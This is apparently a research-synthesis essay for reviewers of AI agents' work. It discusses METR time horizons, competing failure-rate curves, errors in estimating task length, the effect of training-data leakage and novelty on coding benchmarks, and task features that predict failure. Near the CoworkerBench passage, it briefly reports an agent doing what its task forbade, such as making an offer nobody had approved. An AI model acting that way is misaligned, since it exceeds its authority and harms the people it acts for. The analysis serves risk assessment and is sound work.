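- about 3.5 hours on the API, the interface through which companies build Claude into their own software
- about 19 hours in the chat application

The gap between METR's tasks and the API may not mean much. METR's interval for Sonnet 4.5 ran from 59 to 252 minutes, which includes the API's 3.5 hours (210 minutes). A slightly lenient judge could also produce the gap. METR's scoring programs check the result, whereas Claude, the judge for the API tasks, had only the record of the exchange and could not see whether the code later broke or a client rejected the report. If the judge recognized every success but also passed one failure in five, the measured success rate would be 50% at the task length where the true rate was 37.5%. With a slope of 0.81, this alone would stretch a 2-hour horizon to about 3 hours 45 minutes.

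The most likely further explanation for the chat figure is that people were helping. Someone who works with Claude in a chat can break a long job into short requests and have mistakes corrected before going on. An agent on METR's tasks has to get from the instructions to the result alone, and much of the API traffic is also automated. Because the chat figure includes the effect of a person's checking, a reviewer who used 19 hours as the horizon for unattended work would badly underestimate its inherent risk.

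Users also choose which tasks to give Claude, and may stop asking for something after seeing Claude fail at it, whereas METR gives every agent the whole suite, including tasks the agent has no hope of completing. If so, the long tasks in the records are easier for Claude than a random sample of long tasks, which flattens the relation between task length and success. Errors in Claude's time estimates flatten it too, because some tasks recorded as long were actually short. On a flatter curve, a small difference in success rates can move the 50% point by hours.

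Other data from real work suggest much shorter horizons than METR's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 times as long as the one implied by OpenAI's internal records and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can score, while everyday research is messier.

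Longer tasks also fail more often outside the benchmark, so a reviewer can reasonably expect an agent to fail more often on longer tasks of the same kind. But the benchmark's figures in hours don't apply to other work. To estimate how often the agent will fail, the reviewer needs results from work that resembles their own in who chose the tasks, how much a person helped and who judged the outcome.

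### How well can anyone guess human time?

METR can pay people to do a task and time them before it gives the task to an agent. A reviewer has to guess how long a person would take, because having someone do the work would defeat the purpose of using an agent.

The best evidence on such guesses comes from METR's own tasks. For some of them, staff estimated the length before anyone was timed. METR compared these estimates with the times people later took and concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. Even timing one person is imprecise, since 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of about three of the true length.

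The spread METR fitted to these errors implies that only about half of the guesses are within a factor of two, compared with about 63% of single timed attempts and about 92% of geometric means of four successful attempts. The guesses came from researchers who sometimes consulted an expert. Reviewers may do better if they know the work well, or worse if they have thirty deliverables to rate in a few minutes.

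On GPT-5's curve, a task that the reviewer guesses at one hour has a predicted failure rate of 34%:

- If the guess is off by a factor of two, the task really takes 30 minutes or 2 hours, and the rate is 22% or 47%.
- If it is off by a factor of four, the task takes 15 minutes or 4 hours, and the rate is 14% or 61%.

The reviewer would plan for an allowable detection risk of 15%. The right figure is 11% if the task takes two hours and 8% if it takes four. An ordinary error in guessing the task's length can therefore lead the reviewer to plan for missing nearly twice the share of mistakes that the target allows.

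A twofold error changes the failure rate most, in percentage points, when the task is close to the agent's horizon, where it turns 50% into 36% or 64%. For tasks far below the horizon, the change in percentage points is small, but the risk still rises or falls by a factor of up to 1.76, which matters if there are many such tasks.

Random errors in time estimates affect the results for a whole queue less than they affect a single rating. METR fitted its curves to human times that already contained errors, so the curves are flatter than they would be with perfect times. METR's rough attempt to correct for this lowered the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30% and raised their 80% horizons by about 20%, both with very wide uncertainty. But a reviewer whose guesses are about as noisy as METR's times should not make that correction, because the reviewer needs to know how often agents fail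 on tasks that *appear* to take an hour, and the flatter curve describes that. If the reviewer's guesses are noisier than METR's times, long tasks are a little safer than the curve predicts and short ones a little riskier.

Guesses that are consistently too high or too low are a bigger problem. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. GPT-5's failure rate on a one-hour task would be 50% if its horizon were shorter by that factor and 21% if it were longer. METR drops failed attempts, which may be one source of such an error. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after six, METR records two hours. Accounting for the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

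The formula uses only the ratio of human time to horizon, so a bias that changes both by the same factor cancels out. If METR's times are half what they should be and the reviewer's guesses are too, the predicted risk is still correct. A reviewer should therefore guess on METR's scale by picturing a skilled newcomer who succeeds at the task and works without interruption. Looking at a few benchmark tasks with known times before starting would help.

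Asking several people should also help. If four people each guessed as accurately as METR's staff and their errors were independent, the geometric mean of their guesses would be within a factor of two of the true value about 81% of the time, compared with about half the time for one person. The gain will be smaller in practice because people who read the same instructions tend to overlook the same difficulties.

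A language model could also supply the guess. *WeirdML Time Horizons* used a language model's estimates of human times for a separate set of machine-learning tasks and found that horizons doubled about every five months, fairly close to METR's original seven. That is encouraging, but a trend over several years can hold even when the estimates for individual tasks are far off. Similarly, ErnestScribbler found that doubling times in METR's data changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while the horizons changed a lot. A reviewer should compare some of a model's guesses with the time people actually took before relying on them to rate single deliverables.

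## How risky are tasks well within an agent's range?

Few people would knowingly give an agent a job that it gets wrong half the time, so most of the work that reaches a reviewer is probably shorter than the agent's 50% horizon. The estimated failure rate for that work depends on both the horizon and the curve a researcher fits to the results. For a task an eighth as long as the horizon, the usual curves give estimates that differ by a factor of two, and the gap is wider for very short tasks.

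### Three curves

The curves imply different hazards. The hazard is the chance that an agent that has succeeded so far will fail in the next stretch of work. Researchers measure that stretch, like the horizon, in human time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard is constant. An agent would be as likely to fail in the fortieth minute of a task as in the first, and its 50% horizon would work like a radioactive half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent that completes 90% of one-hour tasks would complete 81% of two-hour tasks. Ord's explanation was that a long task has many steps, any of which can ruin the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The constant-hazard curve fitted METR's first results about as well as METR's own curve did, using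 one parameter for each agent instead of two.

Ord gave up the idea of a constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A month earlier, Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, which is common in survival studies, to METR's data. The curve has a shape parameter that allows the hazard to change. The hazard falls if the shape is below 1, stays constant if it is 1 and rises if it is above 1. Ord was persuaded because the shape was significantly below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a more flexible curve always fits better. For the people who had attempted the tasks, the shape was about 0.37.

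The third curve is METR's log-logistic one. Its hazard also falls with length if the slope is 1 or less.

Let r be the human time divided by the 50% horizon. The chance of success is then:

- constant hazard: 0.5^r
- log-logistic with slope β: 1 ÷ (1 + r^β)
- Weibull with shape k: 0.5^(r^k)

For an agent with a 4-hour horizon and a 30-minute task, r is 1/8. With a slope of 0.8 and a shape of 0.6, the three calculations are:

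- constant hazard: 0.5^0.125 = 0.917, so the agent fails about 8% of the time
- log-logistic: (1/8)^0.8 = 0.189 and 1 ÷ 1.189 = 0.841, so it fails about 16% of the time
- Weibull: (1/8)^0.6 = 0.287 and 0.5^0.287 = 0.820, so it fails about 18% of the time

| Human time | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 5 minutes | 1.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |
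| 30 minutes | 8.3% | 15.9% | 18.0% |
| 1 hour | 15.9% | 24.8% | 26.0% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the ratio matters, so the 30-minute row also describes a five-hour task for an agent with a 40-hour horizon.

In a queue of 100 five-minute tasks, a reviewer should expect one or two bad deliverables under a constant hazard, four under the log-logistic curve and seven under the Weibull curve. The choice of curve can also determine whether the audit formula requires any review. With a 5% target and no reliance on existing checks, the formula requires no review of tasks shorter than 18 minutes under a constant hazard, 6 minutes under the log-logistic curve and 3 minutes under the Weibull curve.

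### Which curve fits short tasks?

The data count against the constant hazard but don't show whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is better. Ord notes that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better, but he still leans towards the Weibull, which seemed more plausible before he looked at the data. When METR tested several curves on unseen groups of tasks, the Weibull and most versions of the log-logistic curve did about equally well. This is unsurprising because distinguishing a 16% failure rate from an 18% one would take more than a thousand independent tasks of that length, and METR's whole suite has 228.

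METR did find a weakness in its log-logistic curve, which predicts near-certain success on very short tasks even though agents occasionally fail them. The fitting method penalizes these failures heavily, so a few of them flatten the entire curve. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very short tasks can therefore make an agent look worse than it is on tasks of an hour or two.

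One of METR's alternative curves multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so it never predicts 99.9% success, however short the task. The figure is loosely based on research on human reliability, in which people fail trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. METR did not choose it carefully, but assuming some minimum failure rate makes sense.

Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. A log-logistic curve has to keep rising over that range, so it will make the shortest of these tasks look too safe and the longest too risky. The real error rates for five-minute and thirty-minute tasks may therefore be closer together than the curve's 4% and 16%. However, much of the evidence comes from weaker agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, so the pattern may matter less for current agents.

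### Tasks of the same length are not equally risky

Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's results with a model that gives each task its own difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for an agent as an average task 4.7 times as long.

With so much variation, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which it succeeds on 80% of attempts at tasks picked at random. The second is shorter, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than unusually easy ones raise it. For example, if an agent fails 1% of the time on a third of half-hour tasks, 5% on another third and 50% on the rest, its failure rate is 5% on the typical task but about 19% on a random one. The hardest third accounts for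 nearly nine-tenths of the failures.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21 minutes for typical tasks and less than one minute for random ones. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss took METR's figure to describe typical tasks and concluded that METR overstated 80% horizons about tenfold.

That conclusion did not hold up well in the comments on the post. A METR researcher replied that METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, so the hard tasks are already in the average. Moss accepted that METR's method does not measure typical tasks, but was not convinced that it measures random ones either. A statistician who works with METR had also modelled each task's difficulty separately, and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. That analysis used only tasks on which METR had timed people, while Moss had included tasks with guessed times.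 Errors in those guesses would look like differences in difficulty.

Moss's distinction is useful even if the factor of ten is wrong. A reviewer who knows only a task's length needs the failure rate for a random task of that length, which METR's curve approximates. That rate already includes hard tasks, so the reviewer doesn't need to add a second allowance for them. But someone who can recognize the hard third in the example above can make a much better estimate than the average, because the other two-thirds fail only 3% of the time.

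### Does the risk fall as an agent gets further into a task?

Zhao shows that a curve drawn across different tasks cannot support the claim that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it is past the early part of a task, even though the Weibull result seems to show this.

If every task had a constant hazard, with a half-life of 1 hour for half the tasks and 16 hours for the other half, the average success rate would be 73% on one-hour tasks, 58% on two-hour tasks and 45% on four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 73% at one hour would give 53% at two and 28% at four. The average falls more slowly because most of the longer tasks the agent completes are the ones with the 16-hour half-life. A Weibull curve fitted to these averages would show a falling hazard, even though the hazard is constant within each task.

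Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao proves a general version. With the right mixture of easy and hard tasks, exactly the same log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.8 could arise whether the hazard within each task is falling, constant or rising, so more data of the same kind would not help distinguish these cases.

This matters to anyone who wants to rate one part of a long job, or to know whether splitting the job would make it safer. A reviewer rating a new half-hour task can ignore it, because the curve across tasks already covers tasks of that length.

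Repeated runs supply some of the missing information. For an agent with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8, the chance of completing a two-hour task is 64% whatever happens inside the task. The chance that two separate runs both succeed depends on the shape of the hazard within tasks:

- 47% if it falls (a shape of 0.8)
- 50% if it is constant
- 57% if it rises (a shape of 2)

The more often runs of the same task agree, the more the agent performs as if it always succeeds up to some length for that task and always fails beyond it, so the hazard rises steeply.

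Zhao applied this method to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For nine of the ten strongest models in METR's newer data, the estimates suggested a rising hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing, the result was unclear for all ten. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent and that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every task length.

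### The same steps inside a longer task

Even repeated runs show how the hazard changes within a task only if the first half-hour of a four-hour task is as hard as a standalone half-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. METR's data cannot confirm it, because each task has one length and METR records only whether the agent completed it.

Zhao tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments, with the main analyses fixed before the data came in. The task was a chain of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. The short version was the first half of the long one. Each experiment used 100 new chains, with eight runs at each length.

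In the first three experiments, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked on chains of 24 and 48 steps. In the pilot, it got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step task, a drop of 15.5 percentage points. The drops were 14.0 and 12.8 points at the two randomness settings used in the second experiment, and 9.5 points in the third. In the fourth, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b worked on chains of 48 and 96 steps, and its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 points lower in the longer chain.

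Much of the drop came from the longer prompt. Each prompt listed the numbers for the calculations, so a longer chain needed longer lists. On Qwen3-8B, lengthening the lists alone lowered the score by 11.5 points, although it added only 144 tokens. Asking for more steps had little effect. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop, and asking for more steps seemed to account for about a third.

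These were small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about agents at work. But the experiments show that a step can become riskier because it belongs to a longer task. A half-hour part of a day-long job may therefore be riskier than a half-hour job on its own.

Splitting a long task into shorter ones may reduce errors. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to about that of a short task. In real work, someone would have to check the intermediate result first, because any error in it would carry over into the second task.

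### Why nobody can give a 99% horizon

Some work needs a much lower failure rate than the curves can reliably predict, and Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". For the agent with a 4-hour horizon, the 99% horizon would be 3.5 minutes under a constant hazard, 46 seconds on the log-logistic curve and 12 seconds on the Weibull curve. The log-logistic figure is about 4 times the Weibull one here, but Ord reports a ratio of 20. The ratio is very sensitive to the slope, and raising the log-logistic slope from 0.8 to 1 in this example increases it to about 12.

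METR does not report 99% time horizons, the task lengths at which agents succeed 99% of the time. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. An agent that fails 1% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so a smaller set could easily miss its failures. The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set might leave out the kind that the agent gets wrong.

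The scoring would also have to be almost perfect. If 2% of the tasks were broken or wrongly scored, a flawless agent would appear to succeed 98% of the time, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero. METR adds on its results page that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure reliably how long humans take.

The published 80% horizon comes from the same curve as the 50% horizon, so improving on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon.

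METR points out that some tasks, where mistakes are serious and hard to spot, are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the log-logistic and Weibull curves, an agent with a 4-hour horizon reaches that rate only on tasks that take a person less than two minutes.

### What a reviewer can assume about short tasks

An agent will usually fail less often on a short task than on a long one of the same kind, but a reviewer should not assume that failure will be rare. For well-specified software work an eighth as long as the agent's horizon, a failure rate of 16% to 18% is a reasonable starting point. The 8% implied by a constant hazard is probably too low. If the log-logistic and Weibull curves lead to different conclusions about whether a task needs review, it makes sense to use the higher estimate, because checking a small deliverable unnecessarily usually takes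 little effort.

Fine distinctions between short tasks aren't worth making, because length is a poor guide to their difficulty and estimates of how long a person would take are rough. A reviewer can assign every task under 30 minutes the error rate of a 30-minute task. That probably overstates the risk of the shortest tasks, but it keeps the reviewer from skipping them because of a guess.

These rates don't apply to tasks that are hard for reasons other than length. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday tasks in a simulated organization. The best agent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, failed 32% of them on a single run. Even if every task took a person five hours, the two curves would predict a failure rate of only 16% to 18% for an agent with a 40-hour horizon. The tasks were hard mainly because the agent had to know what it had no authority to decide, promise or share. Of the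 94 tasks with three scored runs, the agent passed some runs and failed others on 32. On half of those 32, in at least one failing run, the agent did something the task required it not to do, such as making an offer nobody had approved.

A reviewer who needs a low failure rate therefore has to establish it from their own work. If an agent completes 59 similar tasks in a row and careful checking finds no serious error, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that its failure rate on such tasks is below 5%. The reviewer would need 299 such tasks in a row without a serious error to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%.

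## Do agents fail more often on work unlike their training?

Novelty, as a predictor of failure, is how little a task resembles what was in the model's training data. Two bug fixes that would each take a person an hour can carry different risks for an agent. A popular open-source project's code was probably in the model's training data, while a company's private code probably wasn't.

A reviewer can't measure that resemblance, but can observe features that usually go with novelty:

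- The code or documents are private.
- The task depends on a library, product or rule that came out after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends.
- The result has to follow house conventions, such as a team's own testing helpers or report template.
- The task needs a rare tool, programming language or file format.

Outsiders cannot search the training data of the leading closed models, so they have to infer what it contains. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on obscure programming languages and estimated exposure by counting public code repositories on GitHub. It found 684,596 tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare. Such counts suggest that a model's training data contains far less of one language than another, but they don't show whether it contains a particular document.

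### What models remember of public tasks

Tests of recall give more direct evidence. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects whose original fixes are public. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) withheld the code and revealed each issue to a model piece by piece. After each round, human experts checked the model's answer for correct details that the prompt had not supplied.

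Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the issues and reproduced part of the actual fix or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of leakage because the milder signs included naming an affected file or function, which a model trained on the project's code might sometimes guess from the bug description.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and evidence that every leading model OpenAI examined had trained on some of the problems and solutions. To find this evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models for 15 turns, varying the prompts to draw out details. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one issue's description and fix when given only the issue's ID number.

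OpenAI found evidence that recall from training makes agents succeed more often, because some of the benchmark's tests check for things that the issue never mentions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning included information about it from Django's release notes. Such recall lowers the published failure rate. It may help less in ordinary work, where a deliverable seldom has to match a name that nobody specified.

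In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) looked for copying by comparing agents' passing solutions with the original ones. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of added lines that two solutions share by the number of distinct added lines across both, so an exact copy scores 1. On refactoring tasks, which reorganize code without changing what it does, the average was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On test-writing tasks, it was between 0.08 and 0.11.

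They found no clear evidence of memorization and no sign of verbatim copying. Still, 0.51 is a large overlap, since two solutions of equal length with that score share about two-thirds of their lines (2 × 0.51 ÷ 1.51). Much of the overlap probably comes from the instructions, because most of the refactoring tasks specified the interface the new code had to provide. But an average can hide a few copies, and a model that remembers how a project is organized has an advantage even if it copies nothing.

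### Low scores on new tasks

Agents often score poorly on benchmarks made of new tasks, but those tasks may also be harder. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) had engineers write 100 original coding tasks and kept 76 of them private. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3% with partial credit, but only 26.6% of its runs earned full marks. By contrast, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had already reached 80.9% by February 2026.

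Little of that difference can be confidently attributed to novelty, because Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that current models found hard, and the typical solution changes 471 lines. They also note that the repositories are public and probably in the training data. The surrounding code may therefore be familiar to the models even though the requested changes are new.

Results on another benchmark, DeepSWE, suggest that difficulty matters more than novelty. Its tasks are also original, but Claude Opus 5.5 solves about 72% of them, compared with a full-success rate of about 27% on the previous benchmark. Stricter grading may explain part of the gap, but novelty can't explain much of it because the two sets of tasks are similarly new.

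Some benchmarks accept only tasks that are newer than the model. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 such tasks from SWE-rebench. It solved 17.3% of them, compared with 46.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Nobody matched the two sets for difficulty, so the gap of almost 30 percentage points could come from memorized SWE-bench Verified solutions, harder SWE-rebench tasks, or both.

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on unusual uses of household objects, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key. The models read descriptions of several objects and chose which part of which object would solve a problem. They did worse when the correct use was rare or unnatural. "Rare" meant that few similar uses appeared in a collection of about 157,000 that GPT-5.2 had generated, so the measure does not show how often a use appears in training data. Rare uses may also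 be harder for anyone to think of. In the main test, the models only chose an object from written descriptions, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can try things out.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar languages

Sharma and Chopra came closer to separating novelty from difficulty by giving models the same 80 problems in different programming languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11% in any of five obscure languages, even when given the language's documentation and several attempts to correct its code. But the designers of these languages made them awkward on purpose. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning, so an expert programmer would also find the problems harder in it than in Python.

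A later study shows how much the agent's tools matter. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave six coding agents a workspace where they could write files and run programs. The best agent's success rate was about 88 percentage points higher than the worst's, so the best must have solved at least about 88% of the problems. In two of the languages, the strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated code in the unfamiliar language, and their success rates fell sharply when the researchers banned this.

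A strong agent may therefore do well on a rare language or file format if it can convert the work into something familiar and test the result. A reviewer has more reason to worry when the agent can't run or check what it writes.

### The same task in disguise

To measure the effect of exposure, researchers need tasks that differ in familiarity but not in difficulty. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes a matched control, a set of unreleased tasks that resemble the public ones in whatever makes them hard:

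inflation gap = score on public tasks − score on matched control

Sharma and Chopra cite a finding that some models scored up to 8% better on a public set of school mathematics problems than on a new version of it. School problems differ too much from work on a large codebase for that figure to serve as a correction. Matching two sets of problems is also harder for software, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a gap can remain even after the sets pass formal matching checks.

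Another approach keeps the task but disguises the code. Chen and colleagues reworded the issues in SWE-bench Verified, renamed the projects' files, classes and functions, reordered definitions and rewrote the code near each bug. The software behaved as before, and the agents' fixes had to pass the same tests. The table converts the agents' success rates into failure rates.

| Model | Failure rate, original code | Failure rate, disguised code | Odds of failure multiplied by |
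|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 27.2% | 33.2% | 1.33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 55.4% | 63.8% | 1.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53.2% | 64.4% | 1.59 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 43.3% | 57.7% | 1.79 |

The failure rate rose by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest rise was for Gemini, which the researchers tested only on the 300 issues with the strongest signs of leakage. For the other three models, the odds of failure rose by a factor of 1.33 to 1.59. On GPT-5's curve, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by 1.76, so making a task about 40% to 80% longer would raise them by the same amount. Novelty of this kind matters, but less than the difference between a one-hour task and a four-hour one.

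Renaming alone raised the failure rate by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue had little or no effect. The agents also took more actions, and more than 80% of the extra actions were spent exploring the code. On one Django issue, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

The new names may have made the code harder to understand as well as less familiar. For example, Django's `QuerySet` could become `LedgerSuite`, which is less descriptive to a newcomer. To check for this, Chen and colleagues disguised the 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's success rate was 17.3% (19 tasks) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise had hurt it on the older tasks by removing familiar cues. But if the disguise had reduced success by the same proportion as on the older tasks, the model would have solved only four or five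 fewer, and chance could easily hide a difference that small.

In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to the code around 54 issues, such as renaming local variables or swapping the two branches of a condition. Success fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in six of 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Most of the effect came from a few issues. Some changes also added decoys, such as unused functions named after terms in the issue, so distraction may explain part of the fall.

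The same experiment is a reason not to assign each model a fixed penalty for novelty. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the models least affected by the changes with one scaffold, but the most affected with another.

### When the model's memory is out of date

A library that changed after the training cutoff can cause more trouble than one the model has never seen. The agent has to look up how an unknown library works, but it may confidently use the old version of one that has changed.

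*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Asaduzzaman and Tian, 2026) tested 11 models on 270 real updates to eight Python libraries. Without comprehensive documentation, only 42.55% of the code examples the models wrote ran in the updated environment. The models sometimes used outdated patterns even when the prompt described the update. Asking them to reflect on their answers raised the share that ran by 11%.

The 42.55% doesn't show how much of the failure came from the updates. Measuring that would require the same models' success rate on parts of the libraries that had not changed. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes somewhat better evidence from the LibEvolutionEval benchmark, where models were less accurate on recently released library versions with little training coverage.

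Agents should do better than models that write code without running it, because an outdated function call often produces an error message that the agent can act on. The greater danger for a reviewer is an old call that still runs but now gives a different result. The same can happen outside software, for example if an agent uses last year's tax threshold in a spreadsheet that calculates without showing an error.

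### Which signs of novelty are useful?

Comparing dates with the model's training cutoff works best for particular facts, such as a library version or a regulation. A reviewer can look up when each one changed and check whether the agent had access to current documentation. Dates are less useful for a whole codebase. The tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE start from code versions with a median date of 4 September 2026, but much of that code is probably older and in the training data.

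**Public or private source.** If a task and its solution have never been public, the model is unlikely to have memorized the answer. But private code can look much like public code, especially if it uses a popular framework in the usual way. Public code also varies in how familiar it is to the model, and a project's popularity is an unreliable sign of that. *FormulaCode* (2026) compared agents with experts at making software run faster. The agents did poorly on the least popular fifth of projects, which had 133 to 202 GitHub stars, and did best against the experts on projects of middling popularity. Their worst results came from projects with 6,371 to 10,343 stars, perhaps because others had already made the easy improvements.

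Agents' success rates also vary by programming language. The best agents that Raghavendra and colleagues tested passed 45% to 52% of tasks in Python but only 17% to 24% in C and C++. C and C++ are widely used and have plenty of public code, so rarity probably doesn't explain most of the gap.

Raghavendra and colleagues found that agents writing tests were better at following repository-wide conventions than at using a particular module's helper functions and patterns. A reviewer can therefore expect more mistakes where the right way to do something is specific to one team or folder.

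A reviewer with a record of past work can check whether the agent has handled this codebase, tool or type of document before. The codebase alone seems quite informative. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that differences between repositories accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' proposed code changes waited for a decision. In the same repositories, this between-repository variance was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people. Waiting time is only loosely related to error, though, since some maintainers answer slowly or distrust AI contributions.

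Similarity to logged tasks measures whether the work is new to the reviewer's records, not whether it is new to the model. An agent may do well on a familiar kind of task that the reviewer has never assigned, so the failure rate is uncertain but not necessarily high. Signals from the model itself, such as token entropy (how uncertain its prediction of each next word is) and prediction residuals (the errors left over from earlier forecasts), require technical access that many reviewers don't have.

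### How much to allow for novelty

The evidence that novelty raises risk separately from task length is moderate for public Python projects and weak elsewhere. The best experiments all found that novelty raises risk, but only modestly. The two experiments that disguised public code did not use a company's private codebase, or show how much novelty improves a ranking of tasks by risk once their length is known.

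The estimate of human time already includes part of the allowance for unfamiliar code, because a newcomer needs longer in a large and confusing codebase. It doesn't account for the advantage that an agent has on public code it has seen before and loses on private code.

Suppose an agent fails on 20% of public tasks much like the one under review, which is in private code. Multiplying the odds of failure by 1.33 to 1.59, as in the disguised-code experiment, gives a failure rate of 25% to 28%. With a 5% target and no reliance on existing checks, the allowable detection risk falls from 25% to between 18% and 20%. The reviewer should check somewhat more thoroughly, but can use the same kind of review.

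If the reviewer's 20% came from private or newly written tasks, the reviewer should not make this adjustment, because the agent had no remembered solutions to help it on those tasks. A changed library or rule still needs a separate check, because the average adjustment is a poor guide to whether the agent used the old version. Before opening the deliverable, the reviewer can often find out which version was current.

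## Do more tools, larger environments and unclear instructions raise the risk?

An agent can fail one task much more often than another that is equally long and familiar. Some of the difference may come from features a reviewer can see before the agent starts, such as the size of the codebase, the tools available and the wording of the request. The largest test of these features used coding tasks.

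### Predicting success from the features of a coding task

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (Al-Haque and Johnson, 2026) analyzes agent runs on 45,769 tasks from 1,553 code repositories. The runs come from Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a public dataset that mostly involves fixing bugs. One open model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempted each task 4.8 times on average, and a run succeeded if the final code passed the repository's tests. The agent solved 49.8% of the tasks on every attempt, 17.7% on only some attempts, and 32.5% on none.

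Al-Haque and Johnson described each task with 54 features that a program can measure:

- 13 patch features describe the correct solution, such as how many lines it deletes and how many separate places it changes.
- 14 repository features describe the codebase, such as the number of files and how deeply its folders are nested.
- 27 prompt features describe the language of the request, such as its length and the number of pronouns per sentence.

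Prediction models were trained on 80% of the tasks and tested on the rest. The AUROC measures how well each set of features predicts whether the agent solved a task at least once.

| Features used | AUROC | Variance in pass rates explained |
|---|---|---|
| All 54 | 0.863 | 41% |
| Patch and repository | 0.861 | 40% |
| Patch only | 0.846 | 38% |
| Repository only | 0.839 | 35% |
| Prompt only | 0.599 | 3% |

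A reviewer usually receives one run, so it matters more whether the agent solves the task in most of its attempts. The AUROC for predicting this was almost as high, at about 0.85.

The features still miss much of what makes tasks hard. They explained 41% of the variance in pass rates. Al-Haque and Johnson attribute some of the rest to chance differences between runs, but that part is probably small. If the runs were independent, the mean and spread of the pass rates imply that knowing every task's true difficulty would explain about 95% of the variance.

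### Scattered edits and large repositories

The three most influential features were the number of lines the correct patch deletes, the number of separate blocks it edits, and the average distance between those blocks. Higher values of all three were associated with failure. Scattered edits matter because the agent has to find every place that needs changing.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), METR's paper on time horizons, gives an extreme example. Adding simple comments to ten Python files in METR's own code took a maintainer less than five minutes, but three models from 2024 failed the job in all of about 30 runs.

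Repository size came next, especially the number of top-level folders. A large repository gives the agent more places to search before it can make an edit. The task with the lowest predicted chance of success, 1.3%, needed only a moderately large patch, but its repository had many top-level folders. The task with the highest, 99.7%, needed a small edit in two places.

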